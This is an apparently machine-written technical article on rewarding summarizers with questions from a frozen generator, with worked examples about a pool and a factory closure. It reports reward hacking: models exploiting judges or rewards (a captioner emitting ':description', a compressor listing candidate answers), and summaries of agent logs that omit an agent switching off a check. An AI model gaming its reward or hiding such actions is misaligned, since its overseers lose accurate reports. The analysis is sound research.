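# Training summarizers on questions from a frozen question generator

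## How a summarizer is rewarded with generated questions

A summarizer is a model that turns a long document into a short one. It is usually trained to imitate summaries written by people, but it can also be trained using only the documents. One model, the *question generator*, writes questions and answers from a document. A second model, the *reader*, then tries to answer the questions from the summary alone. The share of questions it answers correctly is the summarizer's reward, called a *question-answering reward*. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

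The reward measures whether a summary answers the generated questions. Whether it also measures how well the summary keeps what matters in the document depends on what the questions are about. If most of them are about names, dates and numbers, the summarizer may learn to pack its summaries with these at the expense of causes and consequences. But a summary may have to be good to answer a wide range of questions. The central question about the method is which of these happens.

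The idea comes from summary evaluation. Clarke and Lapata proposed a version for human judges in 2010, and *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2017) automated it, by analogy with an exam. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2018) used question answering as a training reward, with questions made from human abstracts. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) was the first to make the reward questions from the source document.

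### One article, step by step

Take an invented news item:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close the Eastgate swimming pool because its roof could collapse under heavy snow. Repairs would cost £4.1 million, more than the council spends on its parks in a year. Two schools will have to hold their lessons at a pool 19 miles away. Ruth Adeyemi, a councillor, opposed the closure.

The procedure begins by choosing answer spans, the stretches of text that will serve as answers. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021), a metric for summaries, follows a common rule and takes every named entity and noun. Here that gives "Tuesday", "£4.1 million", "19 miles" and "Ruth Adeyemi", along with common nouns such as "snow". The choice of rule limits what the questions can be about. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and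 Roth, 2020) compared three rules on 20 news summaries in which annotators had marked the units of content. Questions built on named entities alone covered 57% of those units, and those built on short noun phrases covered 91%. One of the authors wrote all the questions by hand, so the gap comes from the choice of spans and not from poor question writing.

Next a model writes a question for each span. Recent systems often fold both steps into one instruction to a large language model. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, ask for 6 to 12 questions per document, with answers, ranging from "what" and "when" to "how" and "why". Suppose that a generator returns these eight for the pool article:

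- What did the council vote to close? (the Eastgate swimming pool)
- On what day did the council vote? (Tuesday)
- How much would repairs cost? (£4.1 million)
- How far away is the pool that the schools will have to use? (19 miles)
- Which councillor opposed the closure? (Ruth Adeyemi)
- Why did the council vote to close the pool? (its roof could collapse under heavy snow)
- How much does the council spend on its parks in a year? (£4.1 million)
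- What falls in winter and can weigh down a roof? (snow)

The question about parks is a mistake, since the article gives no figure for them. A reader with the full article in front of it will not answer "£4.1 million", and the question goes. The question about winter goes for the opposite reason: the reader gets it right with no text at all, so the answer would reveal nothing about a summary. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, who use questions to train a model that describes images, write both filters as one condition on a question $q$ with answer $a$:

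$$Q = \{(q,a) : M(q, D) = a \ \text{ and } \ M(q) \neq a\}$$

$M(q, D)$ is the filtering model's answer when it has the source $D$ (in their case an image), and $M(q)$ is its answer to the question alone. If the questions are multiple-choice, the model can guess the right answer without knowing it. *CaptionQA* (2025) therefore describes a stricter test for a caption benchmark. A model without the image answers each question ten times, with the options reshuffled, and the question is removed if the model does at least slightly better than chance.

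*EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to cut retrieved text down to the sentences needed for one question, and rewards both correctness and brevity. Without the filters, questions that no amount of text can answer would teach this model to keep everything, and questions that need no text would teach it to discard everything. The filter for wrong answers may also favor questions with short factual answers, because it removes questions that are hard for the reader, and a reader can return "19 miles" word for word more easily than a reason that takes a whole clause.

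Six questions remain for the pool article. The summarizer now writes several summaries of it by sampling, which means drawing each word from its probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest one, so that the summaries differ. The reader receives one summary at a time, with the six questions and nothing else. With a limit of 20 words, and counting an answer as right when it has the same meaning as the stored one, the results might look like this:

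| Summary | What the reader can answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The council will close the Eastgate swimming pool because heavy snow could bring down its roof. | what closes, why | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Eastgate swimming pool, which needs £4.1 million of repairs. | what closes, day, cost | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Ruth Adeyemi opposed Tuesday's vote to close the Eastgate swimming pool; repairs cost £4.1 million, replacement 19 miles away. | everything except why | 5/6 = 0.83 |
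| The council has made a decision about a local building, and not everyone agrees with it. | nothing | 0/6 = 0 |

The summary about Ruth Adeyemi wins because five of the six questions asked for a name, a day or a figure. Few editors would choose it, since it never mentions the danger that led to the closure, but every step of the procedure worked as designed. The example is contrived to make the arithmetic easy to see. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real generators favor such questions and whether trained summarizers learn to favor the same details.

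### Where the questions come from

The questions about the pool are *source-derived*, meaning that the generator wrote them from the document the summarizer has to shorten. They test how much of the document's content the summary keeps. But no summary can keep everything, and a question about the day of the vote counts as much as a question about the reason.

*Reference-derived* questions come from a human-written summary of the document, and they test whether the summarizer selected the same content as the human writer. Arumae and Liu made one question from each sentence of a human abstract, so every question concerned something an editor had thought worth including. This method requires a human summary for each training document, and it gives a lower reward to a good summary that selects different content.

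To check accuracy, the generator writes *summary-derived* questions from the summary under test, and the reader answers them from the source. If the reader finds a different answer there, or none, the summary has probably stated something false. These questions don't detect omissions, so a summary that said only "The council voted on Tuesday" would get full marks if that were true. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compute two scores, one from source-derived questions to measure how much content the summary keeps and one from summary-derived questions to measure its accuracy.

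An editor selects information by its *salience*, the importance that a person or a model assigns to a piece of information in a document. The *generator's preferences* are the probabilities with which it asks about each kind of information, and they may not match salience. *Coverage* is the share of a document's important information that the summary conveys, with importance judged independently of the question generator. Nguyen and colleagues instead use "coverage" for the share of generated questions that can be answered from a summary. Treating that share as coverage in the sense used here assumes that the generator asks about important information.

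To focus source-derived questions on salient content, Chen and colleagues discarded every question that contained none of the document's topic words. For questions of up to 20 words, this raised the correlation between their scores and human scores for ten summarization systems from 0.61 to 0.77 in one setting and from 0.64 to 0.84 in another. For questions of up to 30 words, the correlation hardly changed (0.64 to 0.63, and 0.51 to 0.55), so the filter did not help consistently. Nguyen and colleagues instead tell the generator to focus on key information and rank its questions by importance. This may well help, but the same model still writes the questions and judges their importance.

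### Forms of question and scores for answers

The older form is the *fill-in-the-blank* question, such as "The council voted on Tuesday to close the ____." A simple rule can produce these questions without a model, by deleting a name or another span from a sentence. Their wording stays close to the text they came from, which may favour summaries that copy its phrases. Full questions, such as "What did the council vote to close?", require a trained model. Deutsch and colleagues used a language model trained on 55,000 question-answer pairs written by people. Xing and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because checking an answer only requires comparing letters.

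Free answers are harder to check, and three scores are common. The *F1 score* measures the word overlap between the reader's answer and the stored one. If $P$ is the share of the reader's words that occur in the stored answer and $R$ is the share of the stored answer's words that the reader produced, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. A reader that returns the stored answer "Tuesday" scores 1. Asked for the reason behind the closure, a reader working from the first summary in the table would return "heavy snow could bring down its roof", while the stored answer is "its roof could collapse under heavy snow". Five of the seven words match on each side, so a good answer scores only 0.71. Equivalent answers can even score zero, as the *QuestEval* paper shows with "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", which have no words in common. F1 is still more lenient than requiring an exact match.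 *Less Is More* (2025), on a model that compresses retrieved text, adds F1 to an exact-match reward because exact matches alone are too rare to learn from.

*Reader confidence* is the probability that the reader gives to the stored answer. It rises gradually as a summary makes the answer easier to find, so a near miss still gets some reward. *Answerability* is the reader's estimate of the probability that the summary contains any answer, whether or not it matches the stored one. This allows for paraphrase and abbreviation, but it also gives full reward to false statements. If a summary wrongly says the vote is on Monday, the question about the day is still perfectly answerable. A reward based on answerability therefore needs a separate accuracy check.

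### How the reward changes the summarizer

The reward is a single number for a whole summary, and it comes out of another model's reading of discrete words. Ordinary training, which traces an error back through a network by calculus, cannot pass through that step. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, gets round the obstacle by sampling a summary and then raising or lowering the probability of its words in proportion to the reward. Raw rewards make this erratic, since every summary with a positive score becomes more likely and only the amounts differ. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, subtract a baseline: the reward of the model's own *greedy* output, which is the text it produces by always taking the likeliest next word. They show that a baseline of this kind leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and reduces its variance.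 Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, brought the method to summarization with the loss

$$L = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

where $x$ is the document, $\hat{y}$ the greedy summary, $y^s$ the sampled one, $y^s_t$ its word at position $t$ and $r$ the reward. Suppose that the greedy summary of the pool article is the one with the day and the cost, at 0.50. If the model samples the Adeyemi summary, the bracket is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, and making the loss smaller means making that summary more probable. If it samples the summary with the reason, the bracket is +0.17 and that summary becomes less probable.

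Paulus and colleagues rewarded a summarizer for overlap with human summaries rather than for answers to questions. They warned that a model can raise its overlap score without producing more readable or relevant summaries. Their model trained only on this score reached 41.16, while the one also trained to imitate human summaries reached 39.87, but human raters preferred the second model's summaries.

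Most recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model samples a group of outputs for the same input, and the group's average replaces the greedy baseline. The *advantage* of output $i$, the number that decides how far its words move up or down in probability, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

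with $G$ the size of the group. Further terms keep each update small and hold the model near its starting point. For the four pool summaries the mean is 0.42 and the standard deviation 0.30. The Adeyemi summary gets an advantage of +1.39, the one with the day and cost +0.28, the one with the reason −0.28 and the empty one −1.39. Every word in a summary receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped to answer anything. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually runs with far more samples per input than comparable methods, because an output's value lies entirely in the comparison with its peers.

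Because rewards are compared within a group, a question that every summary answers, or that none does, shifts all the rewards equally and has no effect on the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose three summaries answer three of the six questions and a fourth answers those three plus the day of the vote. The fourth summary gets an advantage of +1.73 for including "Tuesday", more than the Adeyemi summary got for winning by two questions.

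### Why length needs a limit

Without a limit the best summary of the pool article is the pool article, which answers all six questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, make the same point about a closely related reward, in which a fixed model has to reconstruct hidden parts of an AI agent's history from a summary. They subtract a charge for length:

$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda \frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

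Here $Q(S)$ is the quality of the reconstruction, $|S|$ is the length of the summary, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the length penalty. Each added word lowers the reward by the same amount, so adding it helps only if it raises $Q(S)$ by more than that. The share of questions answered can replace $Q(S)$.

Another design rewards closeness to a target length. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine a reward for matching the topics of the source with the term $\exp(-|L_{\text{exp}} - L_{\text{sum}}|/L_{\text{exp}})$, where $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the desired length and $L_{\text{sum}}$ is the actual length. The term equals 1 at the target length and 0.61 at half of it. In their first trials, before they settled on measuring length in tokens (words or pieces of words), summaries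 were up to five times the desired length, where the term is only 0.02. Tungsununtham and colleagues give a shorter text a larger reward when the answer is right and a larger penalty when it is wrong.

Any such limit or penalty is a *length budget*. It keeps summaries short and makes the summarizer choose what to include. With unlimited room, a summarizer could include both the day of the vote and the state of the roof, and it would hardly matter which of them the generator tends to ask about. Under a budget, each detail takes room from others, and the generated questions determine which details earn reward.

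### A frozen generator and fresh questions

A *frozen* question generator keeps the same parameters and instructions while the summarizer trains, so it also keeps favoring the same kinds of questions. Rewards from the start of training remain comparable with rewards from the end, and the generator cannot drift along with the summarizer. But if the generator seldom produces questions about reasons at the start, it will seldom produce them at the end, however much the summaries have changed. Shao and colleagues also tried retraining their reward model at intervals on the latest outputs of the model being trained, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise it. Like the generator, the reader normally stays frozen.

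*Fresh* questions are questions that the generator samples anew for each document or training step. Xing and colleagues instead use stored questions that a large model wrote in advance. Filtering left about 75,000 images with their questions, and each reward is an average over a sample from the image's list. A summarizer trained on a stored list can learn which details the list covers and score higher when the same document comes up again. Fresh questions prevent this memorization, but they don't change what the generator tends to ask about, because each new set comes from the same probabilities. One draw for the pool article may include a question about Ruth Adeyemi and the next may not, but over thousands of articles the generator will ask for the names of dissenting councillors at a steady rate, which a summarizer can learn. Fresh questions also add noise, since the same summary scores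 differently from draw to draw. It seems sensible to use the same draw for every summary in a group, so that differences in their scores don't come from differences in the questions.

### Why do without human summaries

Human summaries are expensive, and for long documents they often do not exist. A model can grade each output directly instead, but a summarizer trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *CapRL++* (2026) reports that one judge of image captions, trained mostly on short captions, rewarded brevity until the captioning model produced nothing but ":description". Model judges can also reward long passages with little basis in the image. Grading with fixed-answer questions depends less on the judge's preferences, and a person can look up which questions a summary failed.

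The same features make the method attractive for overseeing AI systems. An agent that works for hours produces more text than its supervisor can read, and no collection of human summaries of such records exists to train on. A question-answering reward could train a summarizer on the records themselves. What the supervisor learns would then depend on which questions the generator tends to produce, and the supervisor would never see those questions. If the generator produces questions about which files the agent changed and how many tests passed, but rarely about why the agent switched off a check, the summarizer earns little reward for mentioning the check.

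## What the reward favours in theory

The share of questions that a summary answers varies with the questions drawn. Averaged over many draws, the reward depends on which facts the summary conveys and how often the generator produces questions about each one. Training pushes the summarizer toward summaries with a high average reward, so arithmetic can show what these summaries look like before any experiment.

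### The expected reward

Divide a document into separate facts. Let $g(f)$ be the probability that a question from the generator concerns fact $f$, so that the values of $g$ for one document add up to 1. These are the generator's preferences, written as numbers. Suppose also that the reader gets a question right whenever the summary conveys the relevant fact, and never otherwise. If $C(S)$ is the set of facts that summary $S$ conveys, a single question scores 1 with probability $\sum_{f \in C(S)} g(f)$ and 0 the rest of the time. The reward $R(S)$ is the average score over $K$ questions. Averaging does not change an expectation, so for any $K$

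$$E[R(S)] = \sum_{f \in C(S)} g(f)$$

The formula still holds if the questions in a draw depend on one another, for example because the generator does not produce the same question twice. In that case $g(f)$ is the average share of questions that concern $f$.

Coverage can be written in the same form as the reward. Let $v(f)$ be the share of the document's importance that its readers would assign to fact $f$. The coverage of a summary $S$ is then $\sum_{f \in C(S)} v(f)$, which is a sum over the same facts as the reward but with different weights.

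A length budget of $L$ words limits the facts in the summary to $L$ words in total. Choosing among facts then becomes a knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable load. The best choice is usually the facts with the most $g$ per word.

Gillick and Favre (2009), in *A Scalable Global Model for Summarization*, built a summarizer on such a sum. They weighted each pair of adjacent words by the number of source articles that contained it, then selected the sentences whose distinct word pairs had the largest total weight within 100 words. They also checked these weights against human summaries, which contained 3% of the pairs that occurred in one article and 39% of those that occurred in six. In a question-answering reward, $g$ replaces these weights, and the procedure does not compare it with human choices. Since $g$ alone determines which summary scores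 best, the generator is in effect a kind of summarizer. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) make this point about all metrics that work without human references in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*.

The origin of $v$ is less obvious. In *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, Peyrard (2018) proposes that a piece of information is more important the more prominent it is in the source and the less the reader already knows about it. In the simplest version, importance is proportional to $d/k$, where $d$ measures prominence and $k$ measures prior knowledge. Importance therefore differs between readers. Scialom and colleagues give the example of a contract, from which the seller and the buyer may want different information. A generator that receives only the document cannot account for such differences. The calculations below assume one group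 of readers whose $v$ is known.

### A factory closure in six facts

An invented article reports that a factory will close. It contains six facts, which take 32 words to state.

| Fact | Words | $g$ | $v$ | $g$ per word | $v$ per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and town | 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Closing date | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Jobs lost | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
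| Manager's name and age | 4 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| Reason for closure | 8 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Help offered to workers | 8 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.031 |

With a budget of 16 words, the four short facts bring the highest expected reward, 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80, but their coverage is 0.42. The company, the jobs and the reason would serve readers better, with a coverage of 0.68, but their expected reward is only 0.57. Fourteen combinations of these facts fill exactly 16 words, and only two of them cover less than the one with the highest reward. The average coverage of the fourteen is 0.50, so in this example a perfectly trained summarizer would serve its readers worse than a random choice among them would on average.

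The numbers are invented to produce a conflict, but they also show how the conflict depends on length:

| Budget | Facts with the highest reward | Reward | Coverage | Facts with the highest coverage | Reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | company, date, jobs, manager | 0.80 | 0.42 | company, jobs, reason | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 20 | company, date, jobs, manager | 0.80 | 0.42 | jobs, reason, help | 0.40 | 0.78 |
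| 24 | all except help | 0.92 | 0.75 | company, jobs, reason, help | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 28 | all except help | 0.92 | 0.75 | all except manager | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 32 | all | 1.00 | 1.00 | all | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loss of coverage is 0.26 at 16 words, 0.36 at 20, 0.18 at 24 and zero at 32. It rises at 20 words because the summary with the highest reward leaves four words unused. Replacing the manager with the reason would fill them, but would lower the reward from 0.80 to 0.77. A real summarizer would probably use the spare words for part of another fact.

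The generator's neglect of reasons only partly explains why the reward favours the summary without the reason. If the generator asked about all six facts equally often, the summary with the four short facts would still earn 4/6 and the one readers chose only 3/6. A question about a four-word fact counts as much as one about an eight-word fact, and the four-word fact leaves more room for others. The rule of writing one question for every name and noun partly offsets this, since an eight-word reason usually contains several nouns.

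With a per-word length penalty instead of a fixed limit, adding a fact raises the reward if its $g$ per word exceeds the penalty. At a penalty of 0.03 per word, only the four short facts meet this condition. The reason is added when the penalty falls below 0.015, and the help for workers when it falls below 0.010. Including one fact no longer leaves less room for the others, but the facts are added in the same order as under a fixed limit.

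The weights can come from random sampling instead of a model's choice of questions. In the reconstruction reward of Zhang and colleagues, which has such a length penalty, the program divides an agent's history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. Every block has the same chance of being tested, so an event's weight grows with the amount of text about it. This removes a model's bias toward names and dates but favours whatever takes up the most space, which in an agent's history may be tool output.

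### General results on mismatched weights

The factory example illustrates a problem that economists have studied since the 1990s, in which people who do several tasks neglect those that count for little in their evaluation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems. In its model, a system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality. Each aspect has a *distortion index*, which is the weight that guides the system's behavior divided by the weight that people would give the aspect. If the reward alone guides a summarizer, the index of a fact is $g/v$, which is 7.5 for the manager, 4 for the date, 1.7 for the company, 1 for the jobs, 0.36 for the reason and 0.32 for the help.

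The index shows that including something in a test does not guarantee that it gets enough attention. The generator asks about the reason, but the summary omits it at 16 words. The index does not predict the order in which facts enter a summary, however. The manager has the highest index value but is the last of the four short facts to be included. Wang and Huang state that effort follows the index, but their proof works only if people give every aspect the same weight. For a summarizer, $g$ per word is the better guide to which facts are included, and $g/v$ is the better guide to where the reward and the readers disagree.

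Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that if a system maximizes a reward that omits some attribute, and every attribute uses up limited resources, the omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If it were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the resources to raise something that counts. Likewise, in a tight summary, words used on a fact the generator never asks about ($g = 0$) could always go to a fact that earns reward, so the reward favours leaving that fact out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the damage grows without limit, but that result does not carry over to summaries, because omitting a fact loses only the importance of that fact.

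In one of their illustrations, a recommendation system has four sources of value, and its reward includes two of them. Total value rises at first, because the system has room to improve on those two, and falls later as it takes resources from the others. A summarizer that starts with vague summaries could follow the same path. Adding the company, the date and the jobs to a summary with almost no information improves it for everyone, but the harm begins when the summarizer has to remove the reason to earn more reward.

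### Memorized questions and learned preferences

Suppose that training uses a stored list of questions for each document, and let $\hat{g}(f)$ be the share of the list that concerns fact $f$. The difference between the weights in training and the readers' weights has two parts:

$$\hat{g}(f) - v(f) = \big(\hat{g}(f) - g(f)\big) + \big(g(f) - v(f)\big)$$

The difference $\hat{g} - g$ arises by chance from which questions are on the list. If the generator writes five independent questions about the factory article, the probability that none concerns the reason is $0.88^5$, or 53%. If none does, a summarizer that sees the article repeatedly with the same five questions can learn that including the reason earns no reward there. Fresh questions prevent this overfitting because the shares average out to $g$ over many draws. A long list also helps, since the probability that none of 50 questions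 concerns the reason is about 0.2%. A large collection of documents helps too, because a summarizer that sees each article only once cannot memorize its questions.

The difference $g - v$ remains no matter how many questions the generator writes. Even with infinitely many questions, the reason has a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.33. A test with new questions from the same generator would not reveal a problem either, because the summary with the four short facts would again score 0.80 on average.

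*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) separates the same two effects in a model of school exams. It compares exams whose questions students know in advance with exams that draw questions at random from the whole syllabus. Students who know the questions learn only those answers, as a summarizer does with a stored list. With random questions, a student learns an item if the chance that it comes up, multiplied by the penalty for not knowing it, exceeds the effort of learning it. In Lazear's basic model, every item is equally likely to come up. A question generator is more like an examiner who draws at random but has favorite topics, which students can learn even if the questions are kept secret.

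Lazear also shows that keeping exam questions secret can reduce learning. With 100 items, 10 questions and a penalty of 0.5 for each missed question, the expected penalty for skipping an item is 0.05. Students for whom the effort of learning an item is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 will learn nothing for a random exam, but will learn ten items if they know which ten will be tested. A high length penalty can have a similar effect on a summarizer. If the penalty is above 0.0625 per word, including any of the six facts in the factory article lowers the expected reward under fresh questions, so the best summary is empty. A short stored list that happens to contain several questions about one fact might still make that fact worth including.

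The summarizer never sees the questions. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), whose summarizer updates its summary as it reads, formalizes this by assuming that the summary may depend on what the summarizer has read so far, but not on the answers it will have to supply. The summarizer therefore cannot adapt to the particular questions drawn for a document, and relies instead on a learned prediction of what the generator will ask. For example, it may have learned that the generator usually asks about a date next to a verb like "close", and seldom about a clause beginning with "because".

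The generator's unpredictable choices have no lasting effect on this forecast. If it asked for the ages of managers in some articles and not in others, with nothing in the text to indicate which, the summarizer could learn only the average rate. The generator's regular habits do affect the forecast, and some may be good. A generator that asks for reasons mainly in articles where the reason matters would teach the summarizer to recognize such articles. What the summarizer learns therefore depends on how $g$ varies from document to document as well as on the overall share of questions about each kind of fact.

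### How noisy is one reward?

With a limited number of questions, a single reward can differ considerably from its expectation. If a summary answers each question with probability $p$, and the $K$ questions are independent, the standard deviation of its reward is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same formula for right-or-wrong scores on language model benchmarks. For the summary with the four short facts, where $p = 0.80$, it gives a standard error of 0.18 with five questions and 0.06 with fifty. For the readers' choice, where $p = 0.57$, it gives 0.22 and 0.07. The expected rewards of the two summaries differ by 0.23, so scores from five questions can easily rank them in the wrong order. If both are scored on the same five questions, the readers' choice scores higher in 13% of draws and ties in another 19%. With fifty questions, it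 scores higher in fewer than 1%.

This noise cancels out over many updates, and the average reward still favours the four short facts, so the noise does not protect readers. Using more questions makes each reward more precise, but only as a measure of how well the summary answers the kinds of questions the generator tends to produce.

Real questions are not quite independent. If a generator writes five questions together, they will probably not repeat each other, which makes the reward less noisy than the formula predicts, but the reward is noisier if the questions all stay on one theme. Dependence matters more when researchers average over documents, because questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage. A test with five questions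 on each of 100 articles may therefore be much less informative than one with 500 unrelated questions.

Since GRPO compares the summaries in a group, the noise in the differences between their rewards matters more than the noise in each reward. For two summaries that face the same questions, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1 - R_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1) + \mathrm{Var}(s_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2)}{K}$$

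where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their scores on a single question. If each summary had its own questions, the covariance term would be missing. Sharing the questions therefore reduces the noise if the two summaries tend to succeed on the same ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's analysis of such pairs to larger numbers of models.

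Sharing questions helps most when the summaries are nearly alike. Two summaries that convey the same four short facts in different words always get equal scores on shared questions, but with five separate questions each, their scores would differ 68% of the time. GRPO could then turn a chance difference into a large advantage. If one of the summaries omits the manager, sharing five questions cuts the standard deviation of the score difference from 0.28 to 0.16, and the shorter summary can never score higher by chance. Sharing changes almost nothing for the two rival summaries of the factory article, because the covariance of their scores is close to zero (−0.006). In practice, the summaries in a group come from the same model and often overlap heavily, so sharing usually helps.

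Sharing questions also cancels differences in their difficulty. Jeong and colleagues note that an easy question gets a good score even with a poor summary, and they correct for this separately by subtracting the score their model gets without any summary.

Reducing noise in the differences between rewards does not guarantee faster learning. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) studies GRPO for agents whose tools sometimes fail and whose successes a grader sometimes marks as failures. Sharing these accidents within a group always removes their direct contribution to the differences between rewards. But Sakib constructs a case with a single yes-or-no decision in which sharing reduces the variance of the differences by 9% and more than doubles the variance of the resulting updates. When a shared grading error marks every success in a group as a failure, the group provides no learning signal.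 Shared questions carry a similar risk because the questions drawn may miss every difference between the summaries.

In Sakib's training runs with failing tools, sharing raised final success by an average of 5.1 percentage points but missed the preregistered target for learning speed. With grading errors, sharing made no clear difference. The agents used office software rather than writing summaries, so the size of the effect may not transfer to summarizers.

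### When the reward does no harm

The conflict disappears when the summary can be long enough, as it did at 32 words in the factory example. For a real document, that length may be far shorter than the full text. Jeong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the information a summary must lose. The bound falls as the length budget grows, until the summary has room for everything relevant to the questions.

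Their experiment on scientific papers shows such a levelling off. Each paper had five multiple-choice questions, with a penalty for wrong answers that cancelled any expected gain from guessing. The score rose from 34% with summaries of up to 100 tokens to 66% with up to 500, then stayed at about 67% with longer ones, well short of full marks. One likely cause is that the summarizer processes a paper in pieces and cannot recover a detail it has dropped.

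The summarizer also has no incentive to include a fact with $g = 0$, even when it has ample room. Under a fixed length limit, including the fact doesn't increase the reward. Under a length penalty, every word about the fact reduces the reward, however long the summary is allowed to be.

Even if $g$ and $v$ differ greatly, the reward can be harmless in a short summary if both rank the facts in the same order per word. A summarizer that fills its budget from the top of the list then chooses the same facts under either ranking, and this choice is optimal if the top facts exactly fill the budget. A generator might ask for the company's name five times as often as readers would like, but the excess does no harm if the name belongs in the summary anyway. In the factory example with a 16-word budget, the readers' choice earns a higher reward than the four short facts once more than 28% of all questions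 ask for the reason, up from 12%, if the other facts keep their relative shares. This threshold is below the 33% that readers would assign to the reason.

### Assumptions that may fail

The formula for the expected reward treats facts as separate items. Gillick and Favre make the same assumption about their word pairs, and Lazear makes it about exam topics but calls it unrealistic, because calculus is easier to learn after algebra. In a summary, one statement can answer several questions. Suppose the help in the factory article is retraining for all 400 workers who will lose their jobs. The eight words describing the help now also give the number of jobs, and their expected reward rises from 0.08 to 0.28. At 20 words, the best choice becomes the company, the date, the manager and the help, with a reward of 0.88 and coverage of 0.67 instead of 0.42. At 16 words, the best choice, the reward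 and the coverage stay the same.

Explanations and consequences often mention people, places and amounts, so they can earn reward through those details, which is a serious argument in favor of the method. How much this helps depends on how often they include such details and how tight the length budget is. However, a capable reader model may infer an unstated reason from a few details, and the summary then gets credit for something a person would not learn from it.

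The reader also makes mistakes. Let $a(f)$ be the probability of a correct answer if the summary conveys the fact, and $b(f)$ the probability if it does not. Adding the fact then raises the expected reward by $g(f)\,(a(f) - b(f))$ instead of $g(f)$. Guessing among four options reduces all the weights by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. But if answers about names are always right while good answers about reasons score only 0.71 for word overlap, as in the pool example, the weight of the reason falls from 0.12 to 0.085. The scoring method can therefore strengthen the generator's existing bias toward short answers.

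A summarizer may even raise its reward without conveying any facts. *Cmprsr* (2025) reports that a prompt-compression model exploited an early version of its reward by listing many possible answers instead of compressing the text. The sum over conveyed facts cannot describe this behavior, because a reader cannot tell from such a list which answer is true. The developers switched to a reward that compares a summary made from the compressed text with one made from the original.

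Finally, real training stops well short of the maximum reward. Gillick and Favre found that even for their simple sum of weights, a greedy search gave summaries that scored 10% lower than the exact solution. A summarizer also starts from a language model that has learned from human writing what summaries usually contain. GRPO can reinforce only what this model samples, and another term in the training objective keeps the model near its starting point.

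Wang and Huang describe such a mixture with a single number, which measures how far the reward rather than the original goal guides behavior. In the factory example, suppose the reward has a weight of $\alpha$ and importance to readers has a weight of $1 - \alpha$. The best 16-word summary gives the company, the jobs and the reason until $\alpha$ reaches 0.53, and the four short facts after that. The threshold would differ between articles, so across a large collection the reasons would disappear gradually as $\alpha$ rises. A short training run in which summaries keep their reasons is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a longer run.

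## What question generators choose to ask

The factory example used invented numbers for the generator's preferences. Researchers can estimate real ones without a summarizer by running a generator on a set of documents and counting what its questions are about. Older generators' preferences come mainly from a written rule for selecting answers, while a prompted language model's preferences come from its training and prompt and can be found only by counting.

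### Preferences fixed by a rule

SummaQA, the metric from *Answers Unite!*, hides the named entities in a document and has the reader fill in the blanks. Named entities in this field usually include dates and amounts as well as people, places and organizations. In the pool article, "Tuesday" and "Ruth Adeyemi" would each produce a question. The clause about the roof and the snow contains no named entity, so its weight would be zero. Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019) applied the same rule to human-written summaries in their metric APES. As Deutsch and colleagues point out, APES may fail on summaries with few names, and its developers tested it on only eight sets of articles, all about investigations and trials, which contained enough names.

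QuestEval's rule also selects nouns as answers, so its questions can cover the reason. "Roof" and "snow" become answers to questions such as "What could collapse under heavy snow?" A summary has to mention the danger to answer these questions, even though none of them begins with "why". Passages with more names and nouns count for more, whatever they are about, unless the metric's optional weighting of questions corrects for this. For example, a list of the shops that sold a faulty heater could count for more than the description of the fault.

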